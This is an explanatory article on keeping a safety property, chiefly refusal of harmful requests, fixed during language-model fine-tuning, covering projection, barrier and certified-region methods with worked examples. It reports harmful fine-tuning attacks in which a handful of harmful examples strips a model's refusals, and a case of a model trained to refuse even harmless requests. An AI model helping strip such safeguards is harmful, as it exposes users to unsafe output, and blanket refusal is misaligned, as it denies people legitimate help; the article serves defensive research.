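# Keeping a safety property fixed at every step of a training run

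## What it means to keep a safety property fixed while a model trains

Safety-preserving training is an area of machine-learning research that aims to improve a model at one task without weakening a behaviour its developers want to keep. In language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that behaviour is most often refusing harmful requests, such as requests for malware or help with fraud. It could also be honesty or staying under a cost limit. Any of these is a safety property if someone can measure it and say which direction is worse. The strictest form of the goal, per-step invariance, requires the property to stay within its limit after every change training makes to the model, not only when training ends.

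Language models can easily lose their tendency to refuse harmful requests when they are fine-tuned. Organisations that adopt a model often fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset chosen for their own purpose. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, were the first to show that even ordinary data can weaken refusal. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, for one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. Before and after this training, they gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. When they deliberately trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost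 less than 20 cents, the share rose from 1.8% to 88.8%.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models of 3 to 8 billion weights on harmless data from up to five fields, and compared refusal on seven benchmarks before and after. The refusal rate fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Training on maths problems lowered it by at most 5.6 percentage points, while training on general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44. Programming data lowered it by 64.5 points in one Llama model but barely changed it in a Qwen model. Each figure comes from a single run, so noise may explain the small differences, but it is unlikely to explain the large ones.

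### Updates, losses and scores

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them, that determine which words it produces. Training changes them so as to lower a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on its examples. In fine-tuning, the loss on an example is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wanted answer. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a training step moves the weights the opposite way:

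θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇L(θ) for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights. Each change is called an update, or step. Computing the gradient on the whole dataset at every step would be slow, so trainers estimate it from a batch, a few examples drawn at random. An epoch is one pass through the dataset, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights.

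A few updates can be enough to make a model stop refusing harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples for 25 updates (five epochs in batches of 20). The share of harmful test prompts that got unsafe answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. They also tried LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains a small addition to them, the product of two thin matrices. With LoRA, the rate was 2.4% after training on 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

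Some runs do little harm. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, saw almost no change in three recent models after LoRA training on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. Short LoRA runs may therefore be fairly safe on some data. But Seth and colleagues also used LoRA, for a single epoch, and their models refused much less often after training on general instructions. Qi and colleagues found that larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage.

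A refusal rate has no useful gradient because a count of refusals changes in jumps rather than smoothly. Methods that protect refusal during training therefore use a safety loss instead. They compute this loss on a safety dataset, a fixed set of prompts with the responses the developer wants, and it rises as the model moves away from those responses. The safety gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses only 100 safety examples. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses 5,000 and measures each example's loss relative to the model before fine-tuning.

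Developers ultimately care about what the model writes, and the usual measure is the harmful score, the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers in a way a judge marks as unsafe. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the judge is often a moderation model. Papers use different judges and prompts, so their scores are seldom comparable. Many experiments also mix harmful examples into the fine-tuning data to stress-test a defence. The share of these examples in the data, called the poison ratio, is 10% by default in Yi and colleagues' runs and 50% in Entesari and Fazlyab's main comparison.

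A low harmful score can also be worthless, because a model can get one by refusing everything. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer 1,000 harmless prompts with one fixed refusal. The model then complied with none of 520 harmful requests, but it also refused all 200 harmless instructions in a separate test. Any sensible definition of the property must therefore be paired with a measure of whether the model still answers the requests it should.

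### Four claims that are easy to run together

A claim that a method "preserves safety" can mean any of the following:

- At this step, the safety loss does not rise to first order.
- At every checkpoint, the harmful score stays under a limit.
- At the end of the run, the harmful score is under the limit.
- The model also refuses harmful requests that nobody tested.

"To first order" means that the calculation treats the loss as a flat slope around the current weights. If *d* is the update and *g* the safety gradient, then

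L_safe(θ + d) = L_safe(θ) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd + …

where H describes how the slope itself changes from place to place. A first-order guarantee makes g·d zero or negative and is silent about the remaining terms. Those can be tiny and still add up. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that curvature adds 0.0002 to the safety loss at each step. After 5,000 steps the loss is up by 1, and the typical probability of a wanted answer has dropped to about 37% of its starting value, although every single step passed its first-order check. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove that under certain conditions something of this kind must happen: fine-tuning that sets out at right angles to the directions on which safety depends will curve into them.

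A made-up run illustrates the difference between staying within a limit throughout training and meeting it at the end. The developer sets the limit at a harmful score of 5% and saves a checkpoint every 100 updates.

| Updates completed | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 2% | 4% | 11% | 9% | 4% | 3% |

The final model tests at 3% and passes. The checkpoints at 200 and 300 updates were over the limit, so the run fails the per-step requirement. This can happen in real runs. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model on harmless instructions with alarming keywords added at the end, together with ordinary helpful answers. The model's compliance with harmful requests rose early in the run and had mostly disappeared by step 300.

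Safety in the middle of a training run matters even when the run ends well. One reason is that teams do not always ship the last checkpoint; they may stop early or pick the checkpoint that scores best on the task. Another is that some models act while they learn, so an unsafe intermediate version can do harm.

A limit that holds at every checkpoint is also weaker than per-step invariance, unless the checkpoints come at every step, because a model can become unsafe between them. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of test prompts at the start, 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. A developer who tested every ten updates would have seen a safe model at one test and an unsafe one at the next. Testing after every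 update would show the change as it happened, but with 330 prompts and 1,000 updates, it would require generating and judging 330,000 answers.

A limit on average loss can miss failures even when it is checked often. For example, a rule might allow the mean safety loss to rise by at most 0.1. If the loss stays the same on 95 of 100 safety prompts and rises by 2 on the other five, the mean rises by 0.1 and the rule is satisfied, but the desired answer has become about seven times less likely on those five prompts. Entesari and Fazlyab prove the general version of this point and propose instead limiting the share of safety examples whose loss rises by more than a set amount. In their main experiments, the loss may rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the safety examples.

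None of this covers prompts outside the test. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful prompts fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On adversarial questions about fair lending, the share of answers that relied on attributes such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, and refusals fell from 8.3% to zero. The model had already done badly on these questions, but the four-point drop in general refusals did not show how much worse it had become. Results on standard benchmarks can also differ widely. A Llama model that Seth and colleagues fine-tuned on medical data refused 79.5% of the prompts in HarmBench but 22.1% of those in AdvBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests.

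### Ways to restrict an update

The simplest method is to add a penalty, the safety loss times a fixed weight, to the task loss and train on the sum. Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data is roughly equivalent. When Qi and colleagues added 250 to 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca in their 2023 experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of worst-grade answers fell from 31.8% to around 20%, still far above its initial 5.5%.

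An adaptive penalty weight rises while the safety loss is over its limit and falls once the loss is comfortably below it, so the correction comes after the violation. Projection removes the part of an update that points in a forbidden direction, such as directly against the safety gradient. Barrier methods start with the safe set, which contains all weight settings that keep the property within its limit. They restrict how fast an update may approach the edge of this set, more strictly as the weights get closer to it. A certified region is a set of weights throughout which the property has been proved in advance to hold. Training can move freely within the region but may not leave it.

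Barriers and certified regions come closest to the per-step requirement because they aim at forward invariance, which means that a process that starts inside the set never leaves it. The value of such a guarantee depends on what its proof assumes. Entesari and Fazlyab point out that theirs holds only if the trainer knows the exact value and gradient of the safety constraint. Real training estimates both from batches, and sampling noise can push the weights out of the safe set, so they suggest keeping a margin. Their argument also treats the weights as moving continuously, whereas real training updates them in discrete steps. Proofs that safety fails also rest on assumptions. In their main analysis, Springer and colleagues assume that the model's safety behaviour is perfect before fine-tuning starts. They call this assumption idealised but say that weaker conditions are enough.

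An experiment needs no such assumptions, but its results cover only the models, data and prompts it used. Guo and colleagues tested two model families, of 7 and 8 billion weights, on English prompts, and they leave open whether much larger models behave the same way. Even for the models tested, a limited number of prompts can't rule out a low rate of unsafe answers. If a checkpoint gives no unsafe answers to 330 prompts, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, at the 95% confidence level. With 1,000 prompts, that limit falls to 0.3%. These limits apply only to prompts of the same kind as those in the test.

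## Proofs about a single update: projection, barriers and step size

Most methods that protect safety during training work on one update at a time, and a few lines of algebra show what they can guarantee. Let g(θ) be the safety loss minus the highest value the developer accepts. The safe set is g(θ) ≤ 0, and its boundary is g(θ) = 0. The accepted value is a constant, so ∇g is also the gradient of the safety loss, or the safety gradient. Let u be the task direction, the one plain gradient descent on the task loss would take. A safety method replaces u with another direction d and moves the weights by ηd, where η is the step size. To first order, this changes g by η∇g·d.

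### Projection

When ∇g·u is positive, a step along u raises the safety loss, so the task conflicts with safety. Projection picks the direction d closest to u among those with ∇g·d ≤ 0. Any difference between d and u has one part along ∇g and one part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part has no effect on ∇g·d and only moves d further from u, so the best choice has the form d = u − λ∇g, with λ as small as the condition allows. Solving ∇g·d = 0 for λ gives

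d = u − (∇g·u / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g

where ‖∇g‖ is the length of ∇g. If there is no conflict, d = u.

If ∇g = (1, 1) and u = (3, 1), then ∇g·u = 4 and ‖∇g‖² = 2, so the formula subtracts 2 × (1, 1) and leaves d = (1, −1). This direction is perpendicular to the safety gradient, and it still lowers the task loss to first order because u·d = 2 is positive. Projection leaves some progress on the task unless u points exactly along ∇g, in which case d = 0 and the weights do not change.

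The idea comes from research on models that learn several tasks. In continual learning, a model learns tasks one after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. GEM (gradient episodic memory, 2017) stores examples from earlier tasks, recomputes the gradients of their losses at each step, and projects the new task's gradient so that none of those losses rises to first order. Orthogonal gradient descent stores gradient directions instead of examples and keeps every later update perpendicular to them. PCGrad (2020) is for training on several tasks at once. When the gradients of two tasks conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other. Yi and colleagues' SafeGrad applies the same formula to language models, with safety as the second task.

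With several losses to protect, fixing a conflict with one can create a conflict with another. In *UP-MOPD*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the nearest direction that meets all the conditions at once. Their solution subtracts a weighted sum of the protected losses' gradients. The only unknowns are the weights, one per loss, so the extra problem stays small even for a large model.

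### Barriers

Projection takes no account of how much room is left. It forbids any rise in g even when the model is far inside the safe set, and it does nothing to bring g back down once the model is over the limit. A barrier condition does both jobs:

∇g·d ≤ −κg

The positive constant κ controls how fast g may rise toward the edge of the safe set, where g = 0. With κ = 1, g may rise at a rate of at most 0.5 when it is −0.5, and at most 0.01 when it is −0.01. At the edge, g cannot rise. If g is 0.2, the model is outside the safe set and g must fall at a rate of at least 0.2.

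The nearest permitted direction again has the form d = u − λ∇g, for the same reason as before. If u already meets the condition, λ is zero. Otherwise, setting ∇g·d equal to −κg gives

λ = (∇g·u + κg) / ‖∇g‖²

In the example above, with g = −0.5 and κ = 1, λ is (4 − 0.5)/2 = 1.75 and d is (1.25, −0.75). This d keeps slightly more of the task's original direction than projection does, and g rises at exactly the permitted rate of 0.5. Entesari and Fazlyab use this formula in their fine-tuning filter, where g measures the share of safety examples that have got worse.

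Setting κ to zero reduces the barrier rule to plain projection. *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming* (Allibhoy and Cortés, 2022) shows that as κ grows without limit, the rule approaches one that leaves the task direction unchanged inside the safe set and projects only at the edge.

If the weights moved continuously, with velocity d, the barrier would keep them in the safe set forever. The rate of change of g over time would be ∇g·d, so the condition says that dg/dt + κg ≤ 0. Multiplying by e^(κt), which is always positive, turns the left side into the rate of change of e^(κt)g. That quantity can therefore never increase, which means that

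g(t) ≤ e^(−κt) g(0)

If g starts at or below zero, it stays there, a property called forward invariance. If it starts above zero, the excess shrinks exponentially. Training that starts from a safe model could therefore stop at any moment and return a safe model.

The proof requires that a permitted direction exist. With one constraint, this fails only if ∇g is zero at or outside the edge. With several constraints, some direction must lower all the losses that are at their limits, which is impossible if two safety requirements need the weights to move in opposite directions. The permitted direction must also vary smoothly enough with the weights for the motion to be well defined. Allibhoy and Cortés prove that it does under standard regularity conditions.

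Sun, Kim and How (2020), in *FISAR*, applied the barrier condition to the weights of a reinforcement-learning policy and warned that the projected direction may no longer improve task performance. With the formula above, the projected direction can worsen performance only when the weights are outside the safe set, because they then have to move back towards its edge. Inside the set, leaving the weights unchanged is always allowed, and that is nearer to u than any direction that would worsen performance.

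The barrier constant also has a natural scale. Multiplying the condition by η and adding g to both sides gives

g + η∇g·d ≤ (1 − ηκ) g

The left side is the first-order prediction of g after the step. Inside the safe set, ηκ is the share of the remaining room that one step may use. When κ = 1/η, the right side is zero, so the condition is simply that the predicted g must not exceed zero. This is the linearised constraint, which replaces g with its straight-line approximation at the current weights. A larger κ would allow even the predicted g to cross the limit. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to 1/η, which is 100,000 at their learning rate of 0.00001.

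Wang and Fazlyab (2025), in *Anytime-Feasible First-Order Optimization via Safe Sequential QCQP*, note that sequential quadratic programming, a long-established method for constrained problems, also relies on linearised constraints. Because the real constraint is curved, a step can violate it even from a safe starting point.

### What a finite step does

How far the straight-line prediction can be wrong depends on how quickly the safety gradient changes. Suppose that moving the weights by a distance s changes ∇g by at most Ls. The smoothness constant L (not a loss, despite the letter) then gives an upper bound on g after a step:

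g(θ + ηd) ≤ g(θ) + η∇g·d + Lη²‖d‖²/2

If the direction is perpendicular to the safety gradient, the middle term is zero but the last term remains, so a single step can raise g by up to Lη²‖d‖²/2. Halving the step size cuts this error to a quarter but doubles the number of steps needed to cover the same distance, so the total error only halves.

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and the safe set is x² + y² ≤ 1, so g = x² + y² − 1. Training starts on the edge at (1, 0), and the task update always points along the tangent to the circle at the current point. The tangent is perpendicular to ∇g = (2x, 2y), so projection leaves the update unchanged. But a straight step along the tangent leaves the circle. By Pythagoras' theorem, each step of length η adds η² to x² + y², so the violation accumulates. Since L = 2, each rise is the largest the bound allows.

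After 100 steps of size 0.1, x² + y² is 2.0. After 1,000 steps of size 0.01, which cover the same total distance of 10, it is 1.1. Both runs end outside the safe set, even though every step passes its first-order check.

Computing the tangent only once, at the start, is much worse. The point then moves in a straight line to (1, 10), where x² + y² is 101, however small the steps are. Orthogonal gradient descent has this risk because it stores its directions, while GEM recomputes them.

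Projection never corrects an earlier error, so on the circle the excess grows for as long as training lasts. The barrier does correct earlier errors. Each step adds about η² to g and removes about ηκg, so g settles at about η/κ. With κ = 1 and η = 0.1, x² + y² settles near 1.1. Raising κ to 1/η = 10 lowers it to about 1.01, which is the error of a single step. The developer can also give the barrier a slightly stricter limit than the real one. With a limit of 0.89 instead of 1, and κ = 1, x² + y² settles at about 0.99, inside the real limit.

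| Rule | Steps | x² + y² at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent computed once | any number, total length 10 | 101 |
| Current tangent | 100 of 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Current tangent | 1,000 of 0.01 | 1.1 |
| Barrier, κ = 1 | 100 of 0.1 | 1.10 |
| Barrier, κ = 10 | 100 of 0.1 | 1.01 |
| Barrier, κ = 1, limit set to 0.89 | 100 of 0.1 | 0.99 |

Wang and Fazlyab use the same circle to show why checking each step and shrinking it when it fails is not enough. At the edge, the barrier can return a direction exactly along the tangent, and then every step, however short, leaves the safe set. A procedure that keeps shortening the step until the result is safe would get stuck. They therefore make the condition stricter by an amount that grows with the length of the update:

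∇g·d ≤ −κg − w‖d‖²

Putting this into the bound for a finite step gives

g(θ + ηd) ≤ (1 − ηκ) g(θ) + (Lη²/2 − ηw) ‖d‖²

If g(θ) ≤ 0, η ≤ 1/κ and η ≤ 2w/L, both terms on the right are at or below zero. Every discrete step that starts in the safe set then ends there, so invariance no longer depends on continuous motion. In the circle example, w = 0.1 is enough for steps of 0.1. It tilts the direction inwards by about three degrees, so a step that starts on the edge ends exactly on the edge.

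This guarantee holds at every step, but it is hard to apply to a language model in practice. Nobody knows L for a network with billions of weights. Wang and Fazlyab's method doesn't need L. It tries a step, checks the actual constraint, and shortens the step if the check fails. They prove that a safe step of reasonable length always exists. But each check needs the exact value of g, which for Entesari and Fazlyab's 5,000 safety examples would mean running the model on all of them at least once per update. Wang and Fazlyab tested their method on planning the movements of several agents, where evaluating a constraint takes little computation.

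### Noise in the safety estimates

When g and ∇g are estimated from a batch, the formulas constrain the estimated safety loss instead of the true one. Entesari and Fazlyab, for example, draw 10 safety examples per step. Noise in the safety gradient weakens the constraint, but noise in the task gradient doesn't, because projection acts on whatever update the task batch produces.

Suppose the true safety gradient is (1, 0, 0) and the task direction is (1, 1, 0), so that ∇g·u = 1. Sampling noise makes the estimated safety gradient (1, 0, 1). Projecting against the estimate gives d = (0.5, 1, −0.5), which is perpendicular to the estimate. But its dot product with the true gradient is 0.5, so half of the conflict remains. The same amount remains if the noise has the opposite sign and the estimate is (1, 0, −1), so the errors don't cancel out over many steps.

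With millions of weights, random noise is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so this small example is close to the typical case. When the noise is as long as the safety gradient, about half of the conflict remains, and when it is three times as long, about 90% remains. Larger batches reduce the noise slowly, since halving its length takes four times as many examples.

Errors in the value of g also affect the barrier. If the estimate of g from a batch is −0.05 when the model is actually on the edge, a barrier with κ = 1/η lets the next step raise g by 0.05. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a constant margin ρ to the estimate, so that the barrier acts as though the model were nearer to the edge than estimated. The size of ρ needed depends on the noise in both g and ∇g, which varies with the model, the data and the batch size.

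A trainer can get a probabilistic safety guarantee by collecting enough data before each update. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) do this for reinforcement learning in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*. They combine a quadratic margin like Wang and Fazlyab's with statistical bounds on the estimates, and calculate how many episodes are enough for a safe policy to stay safe after the update, with any probability the user chooses.

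That probability applies to only one update, and the risks add up over a run. If each update has an independent 0.1% chance of breaking the limit, a run of 1,000 updates has only a 37% chance of never breaking it. To raise that to 99%, the risk per update can be at most about 0.001%.

### Optimisers that change the update after the check

The formulas so far assume that the weights move by exactly ηd. Language-model training seldom works this way, because it normally uses the optimiser Adam or its variant AdamW. Both average the gradient over recent steps (momentum) and divide each coordinate by a running estimate of its typical size. AdamW also shrinks all the weights slightly towards zero (weight decay). If a method corrects the gradient before passing it to the optimiser, each of these operations can undo the correction.

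Rescaling alone can make a projected step raise the safety loss. Suppose the safety gradient is (1, −1) and the projected task gradient is (1, 1). The two are perpendicular, so a plain descent step along (−1, −1) leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order. If the optimiser multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 1, the step becomes (−0.1, −1). Its dot product with the safety gradient is −0.1 + 1 = 0.9, which is positive, so the step now raises the safety loss.

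Zhu and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen even when the gradient step is safe by some margin. In their example, a gradient step would lower two losses, but rescaling it by (0.1, 1) makes it raise one of them. They also measured how often the problem occurs when AdamW trains one model to imitate two teachers, a medical specialist and a generalist. On 1,391 steps, they checked whether the raw gradient and the optimiser's actual update would raise either teacher's loss to first order. The two checks disagreed on 9.99% of the steps. On 1.65%, or about 23 steps, the gradient passed but the actual update failed. On the remaining 8.34%, the gradient failed but the actual update passed, so a gradient-based correction would have been unnecessary.

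These gradients had not been projected. A projected gradient lies exactly on the boundary between raising and lowering the safety loss, so a small distortion can move it to either side, and the failure rate after projection could be higher.

The size of the leak depends on how unevenly the optimiser scales the coordinates. If it multiplied them all by the same number, perpendicular directions would stay perpendicular. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) bounds the leak by the product of the two vectors' lengths and the largest deviation of any scaling factor from the average. In the example with factors 0.1 and 1, both vectors have length √2 and the deviation is 0.45, so the bound is 0.9. The leak in the example equals this bound, so the example is a worst case.

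Measurements on language models suggest that the typical leak is much smaller. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, trained three models of 7 to 13 billion weights to refuse harmful requests but answer harmless ones that sound alarming. They removed the part of the harmless requests' gradients that lay in a subspace associated with refusal. After AdamW rescaled the gradients, the part that leaked back into the subspace was 3.6% to 4.7% of the gradient's length. The overlap was still 84% to 89% lower than with the same rescaling but no projection.

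Chen and colleagues took these measurements at the end of training, with weight decay switched off, and the figures cover rescaling but not momentum. Momentum is a separate problem because it carries old updates forward, and an update that was perpendicular to the safety gradient 10 steps ago may not be perpendicular to it now. *Accelerated Safe Gradient Flow* (2026) builds a barrier into the equations for momentum by restricting the acceleration of the weights. The paper proves forward invariance for a safe set defined over both position and velocity, but only for continuous motion and strongly convex problems, whose loss surface is a single bowl, unlike those of neural networks.

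A simpler remedy is to apply the projection last. Zhu and colleagues let AdamW compute its complete update, including momentum and weight decay, and then replace it with the nearest update that raises none of the protected losses to first order. Rounding the weights to limited precision can bring back a small violation, so they check the result again after rounding. If they cannot repair the violation, they leave the weights unchanged for that step. Projecting the complete update keeps the first-order guarantee for the current batch under any optimiser, though the curvature error from the finite step remains.

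In their experiment, the model with this correction averaged 60.03 on eight benchmarks of medical knowledge, mathematics and general ability. It averaged 59.00 when they projected the gradient before AdamW and 59.13 without projection, so projecting before the optimiser did not raise the average. The differences are small, and the benchmarks do not measure safety.

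## Proofs about whole regions of weights

The methods in the previous section check or correct each update. With a certified region, the developer instead proves once, before training starts, that every weight setting in the region is safe. Training then runs as usual, and whenever an update moves the weights outside the region, the trainer returns them to the nearest point inside. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach and tests it on classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes.

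### Safe mechanisms and invariant domains

Let φ(θ, x, y) measure how badly a model with weights θ does on input x with correct answer y. An update mechanism M takes the current weights and a new dataset D′ and returns a change to the weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call M δ-safe if

E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ for every dataset D′

where E is the average over examples of the original task. "Every dataset" includes one that an attacker wrote. The definition does not require the model to learn anything from D′, so a mechanism that never changes the weights is δ-safe, provided the original model is within the limit.

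A locally invariant domain is a connected set T of weight settings that contains the current weights. Every setting θ′ in T provably satisfies E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ, so T lies inside the safe set. Any training method becomes δ-safe if it ends by projecting the weights onto T. If it projects after every update, each intermediate model also lies in T, so the guarantee holds at every step.

Curvature, momentum and rescaling by the optimiser can't break this guarantee, because the proof depends only on where the weights end up. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say their guarantee works with any training algorithm, since it needs only a projection at the end, whereas barrier updates need an estimate of the safety gradient at every step. This matters because methods for training language models change quickly, and a guarantee tied to one of them would soon be out of date.

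### Why the regions are boxes

The single point θ is a valid domain, but training cannot change the weights without leaving it, so the aim is to find the largest valid domain. Searching over all possible shapes is intractable, and even checking one simple region is hard. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) proved this for regions in which each weight may vary within its own interval. Deciding whether the output is safe for every such weight setting is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has no real solution, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. This holds even for one input, and narrowing the intervals does not make the problem easier. The proof assumes that the network uses some weights in two places, as convolutional layers do.

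These proofs are difficult because a weight in a late layer multiplies values that depend on earlier weights, so the output is a polynomial in the weights.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues make the problem tractable by giving up some of the safe region. In their experiments, T is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Projection then just moves any weight outside its limits to the nearer limit. They also replace the exact check with a conservative one that may reject a safe box but never accepts an unsafe one.

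A box can leave out much of the safe set. In the circle example, the safe set was x² + y² ≤ 1, and the largest box inside it is a square that covers 64% of the area. Training started at (1, 0), on the edge, and any box inside the circle that contains this point is flat, so y could not change. A model therefore needs to be some distance inside the safe set before anyone can build a useful box around it. The share left out grows with the number of weights. If the safe set is a ball of radius 1 in a million dimensions, a box that treats all weights alike lets each move by only 0.001 from the centre, although any one of them could safely move by 1 on its own.

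### How intervals pass through a layer

The cautious check is interval bound propagation. It carries a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network from one layer to the next. Suppose a neuron has inputs 2 and 1 and weights 1 and −0.5, so its output h is 1.5. If each weight may move by 0.1, then

- the lowest output is 2 × 0.9 + 1 × (−0.6) = 1.2
- the highest output is 2 × 1.1 + 1 × (−0.4) = 1.8

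The next operation is usually an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so applying it to both ends gives a valid new interval, which in this case is still [1.2, 1.8].

Now suppose the last layer uses fixed weights to compute two class scores, 2h for the correct class and h for the wrong one. Their intervals are [2.4, 3.6] and [1.2, 1.8]. In the worst case, the correct class scores 2.4 and the wrong class scores 1.8, so every weight setting in the box classifies this example correctly. Repeating the calculation for all examples and counting those that pass gives a minimum accuracy for the whole box. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the model normally.

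If each weight may move by 0.3 instead, h lies in [0.6, 2.4] and the scores lie in [1.2, 4.8] and [0.6, 2.4]. The check now fails because the lowest value of the first score, 1.2, is below the highest value of the second, 2.4. But the model is right everywhere in the box, because 2h is greater than h whenever h is positive. The check misses this because interval arithmetic bounds the two scores separately, although both depend on the same h. In this example, it accepts movements of up to about 0.17, while the true limit is 0.5.

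### Searching for a large box

To find a large box, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues treat the limits of the intervals as quantities to optimise. They look for a high value of

size(T) + λ(δ − B(T))

where B(T) is the interval bound on the average of φ over the box and λ is an adaptive penalty weight. The search, a primal-dual method, alternates between changing the intervals to raise the expression and adjusting λ. Accuracy, like a refusal rate, has no useful gradient, so during the search they use the average probability of the correct class instead.

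The search can stop at a box that breaks the limit, so the bound is recomputed accurately for the final box. This last calculation is the certificate, so a poor search can produce a small or useless box but not a false certificate.

The boxes that were best for learning a second task appeared early in the search, and later ones were larger but worse. The search had widened the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output and kept the important weights almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues now save boxes during the search and, in training, project the weights onto whichever box is nearest or gives the lowest loss.

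Knowing something about the next task helps much more. In one test on handwritten digits, accuracy on a second task was 20% with an ordinary box. Using a small sample of the second task's data to choose which weights could move, and freezing the other 82.5%, raised accuracy to 73%. That figure is an average over 15 runs, with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points. Without the sample, the best result from freezing weights was 39%.

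### What the experiments certified

The main experiments test continual learning. In Split-MNIST, a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer learns five pairs of digits, one pair after another. After each pair, the trainer computes a new box and intersects it with the old one, so the limits for all earlier pairs still hold. In the hardest version, where the network must choose among all the digits seen so far, the method was competitive with standard ways of reducing forgetting over 100 runs. Accuracy still fell for every method as the pairs accumulated, but only the box methods guaranteed a minimum accuracy.

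On two of these tasks, the method took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training. Finding the box took 13 of the 27 extra seconds.

The Split-CIFAR10 experiment uses small photographs and a larger pretrained network, ResNet18. All the network's weights train on the first pair of classes. After that, only the final classification layer changes, and the box covers only this layer. The results over 15 runs resembled those for digits. In telling animals from vehicles, the method was consistently more accurate than the others, but its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the others reached.

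In their experiments with language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained only a linear layer, which is narrower than the phrase "foundation model fine-tuning" suggests. The layer's inputs were embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model computes to represent a text, from five models, including ones from OpenAI and Alibaba. The researchers first trained the layer to recognise hate speech in Jigsaw, a collection of online comments. They then certified a box for the layer and trained the layer on each of five other hate-speech datasets. In a similar experiment, they started with sentiment analysis in English and moved on to other languages.

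The certified minimum on the original data was high enough to be useful in both experiments. Compared with a baseline that penalises changes to important weights, accuracy on the new data was sometimes slightly lower and sometimes equal or better. In the hate-speech experiment, the baseline used only one of the five embedding models, so differences in accuracy could come from the embeddings as well as the box.

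These results certify a linear layer on top of a language model that never changes, so they don't show whether a chatbot would keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. A linear layer is also the easiest case for interval bounds, because its inputs are fixed and each class score has its own weights. The bounds therefore can't lose the connection between scores, as they did in the example above.

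### The earlier method, InterContiNet

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) had already used weight boxes. Its method, InterContiNet, trains the network on each new task inside the previous task's box. It then shrinks the new box from the widest intervals that fit until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. On images of clothing, the network reached 95.3% on the first task, and setting the fraction to 95% guaranteed that accuracy on the training data would stay above about 90.5%. Setting it to 5% made the guarantee almost useless, but measured accuracy on the first task still stayed above 90%.

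InterContiNet searches for any valid box, while Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for a large one and correct for the limited number of test examples. They found that InterContiNet's boxes tended to collapse. In the timing test, InterContiNet took 52 seconds to find its boxes, four times as long as their own method. A later variant, *HINT* (2024), uses a second network to generate the intervals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues left HINT out of their comparison because nothing strictly prevents the second network from changing intervals that have already been certified.

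### Depth, samples and what lies outside the certificate

Interval bounds get looser with every layer. Suppose a layer replaces two numbers a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Applying it twice gives back a and b, but intervals of width 1 come out with width 2. After 24 such layers, the outputs are still a and b, but the intervals have width 4,096.

A change to an early layer passes through all the later ones, so the search has to give early weights very narrow intervals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that in a deep network the early layers can end up frozen, with only the last layers free to learn. They say their method applies in principle to models of any size. The certificate would be valid at any size, but the box might be too small for the model to learn anything.

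Other shapes can represent how weights depend on each other. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which bounds the weights that training could reach if someone tampered with the data, describes two of them. One requires solving a set of optimisation problems at every training step. The other, which is the most precise, requires solving NP-hard problems.

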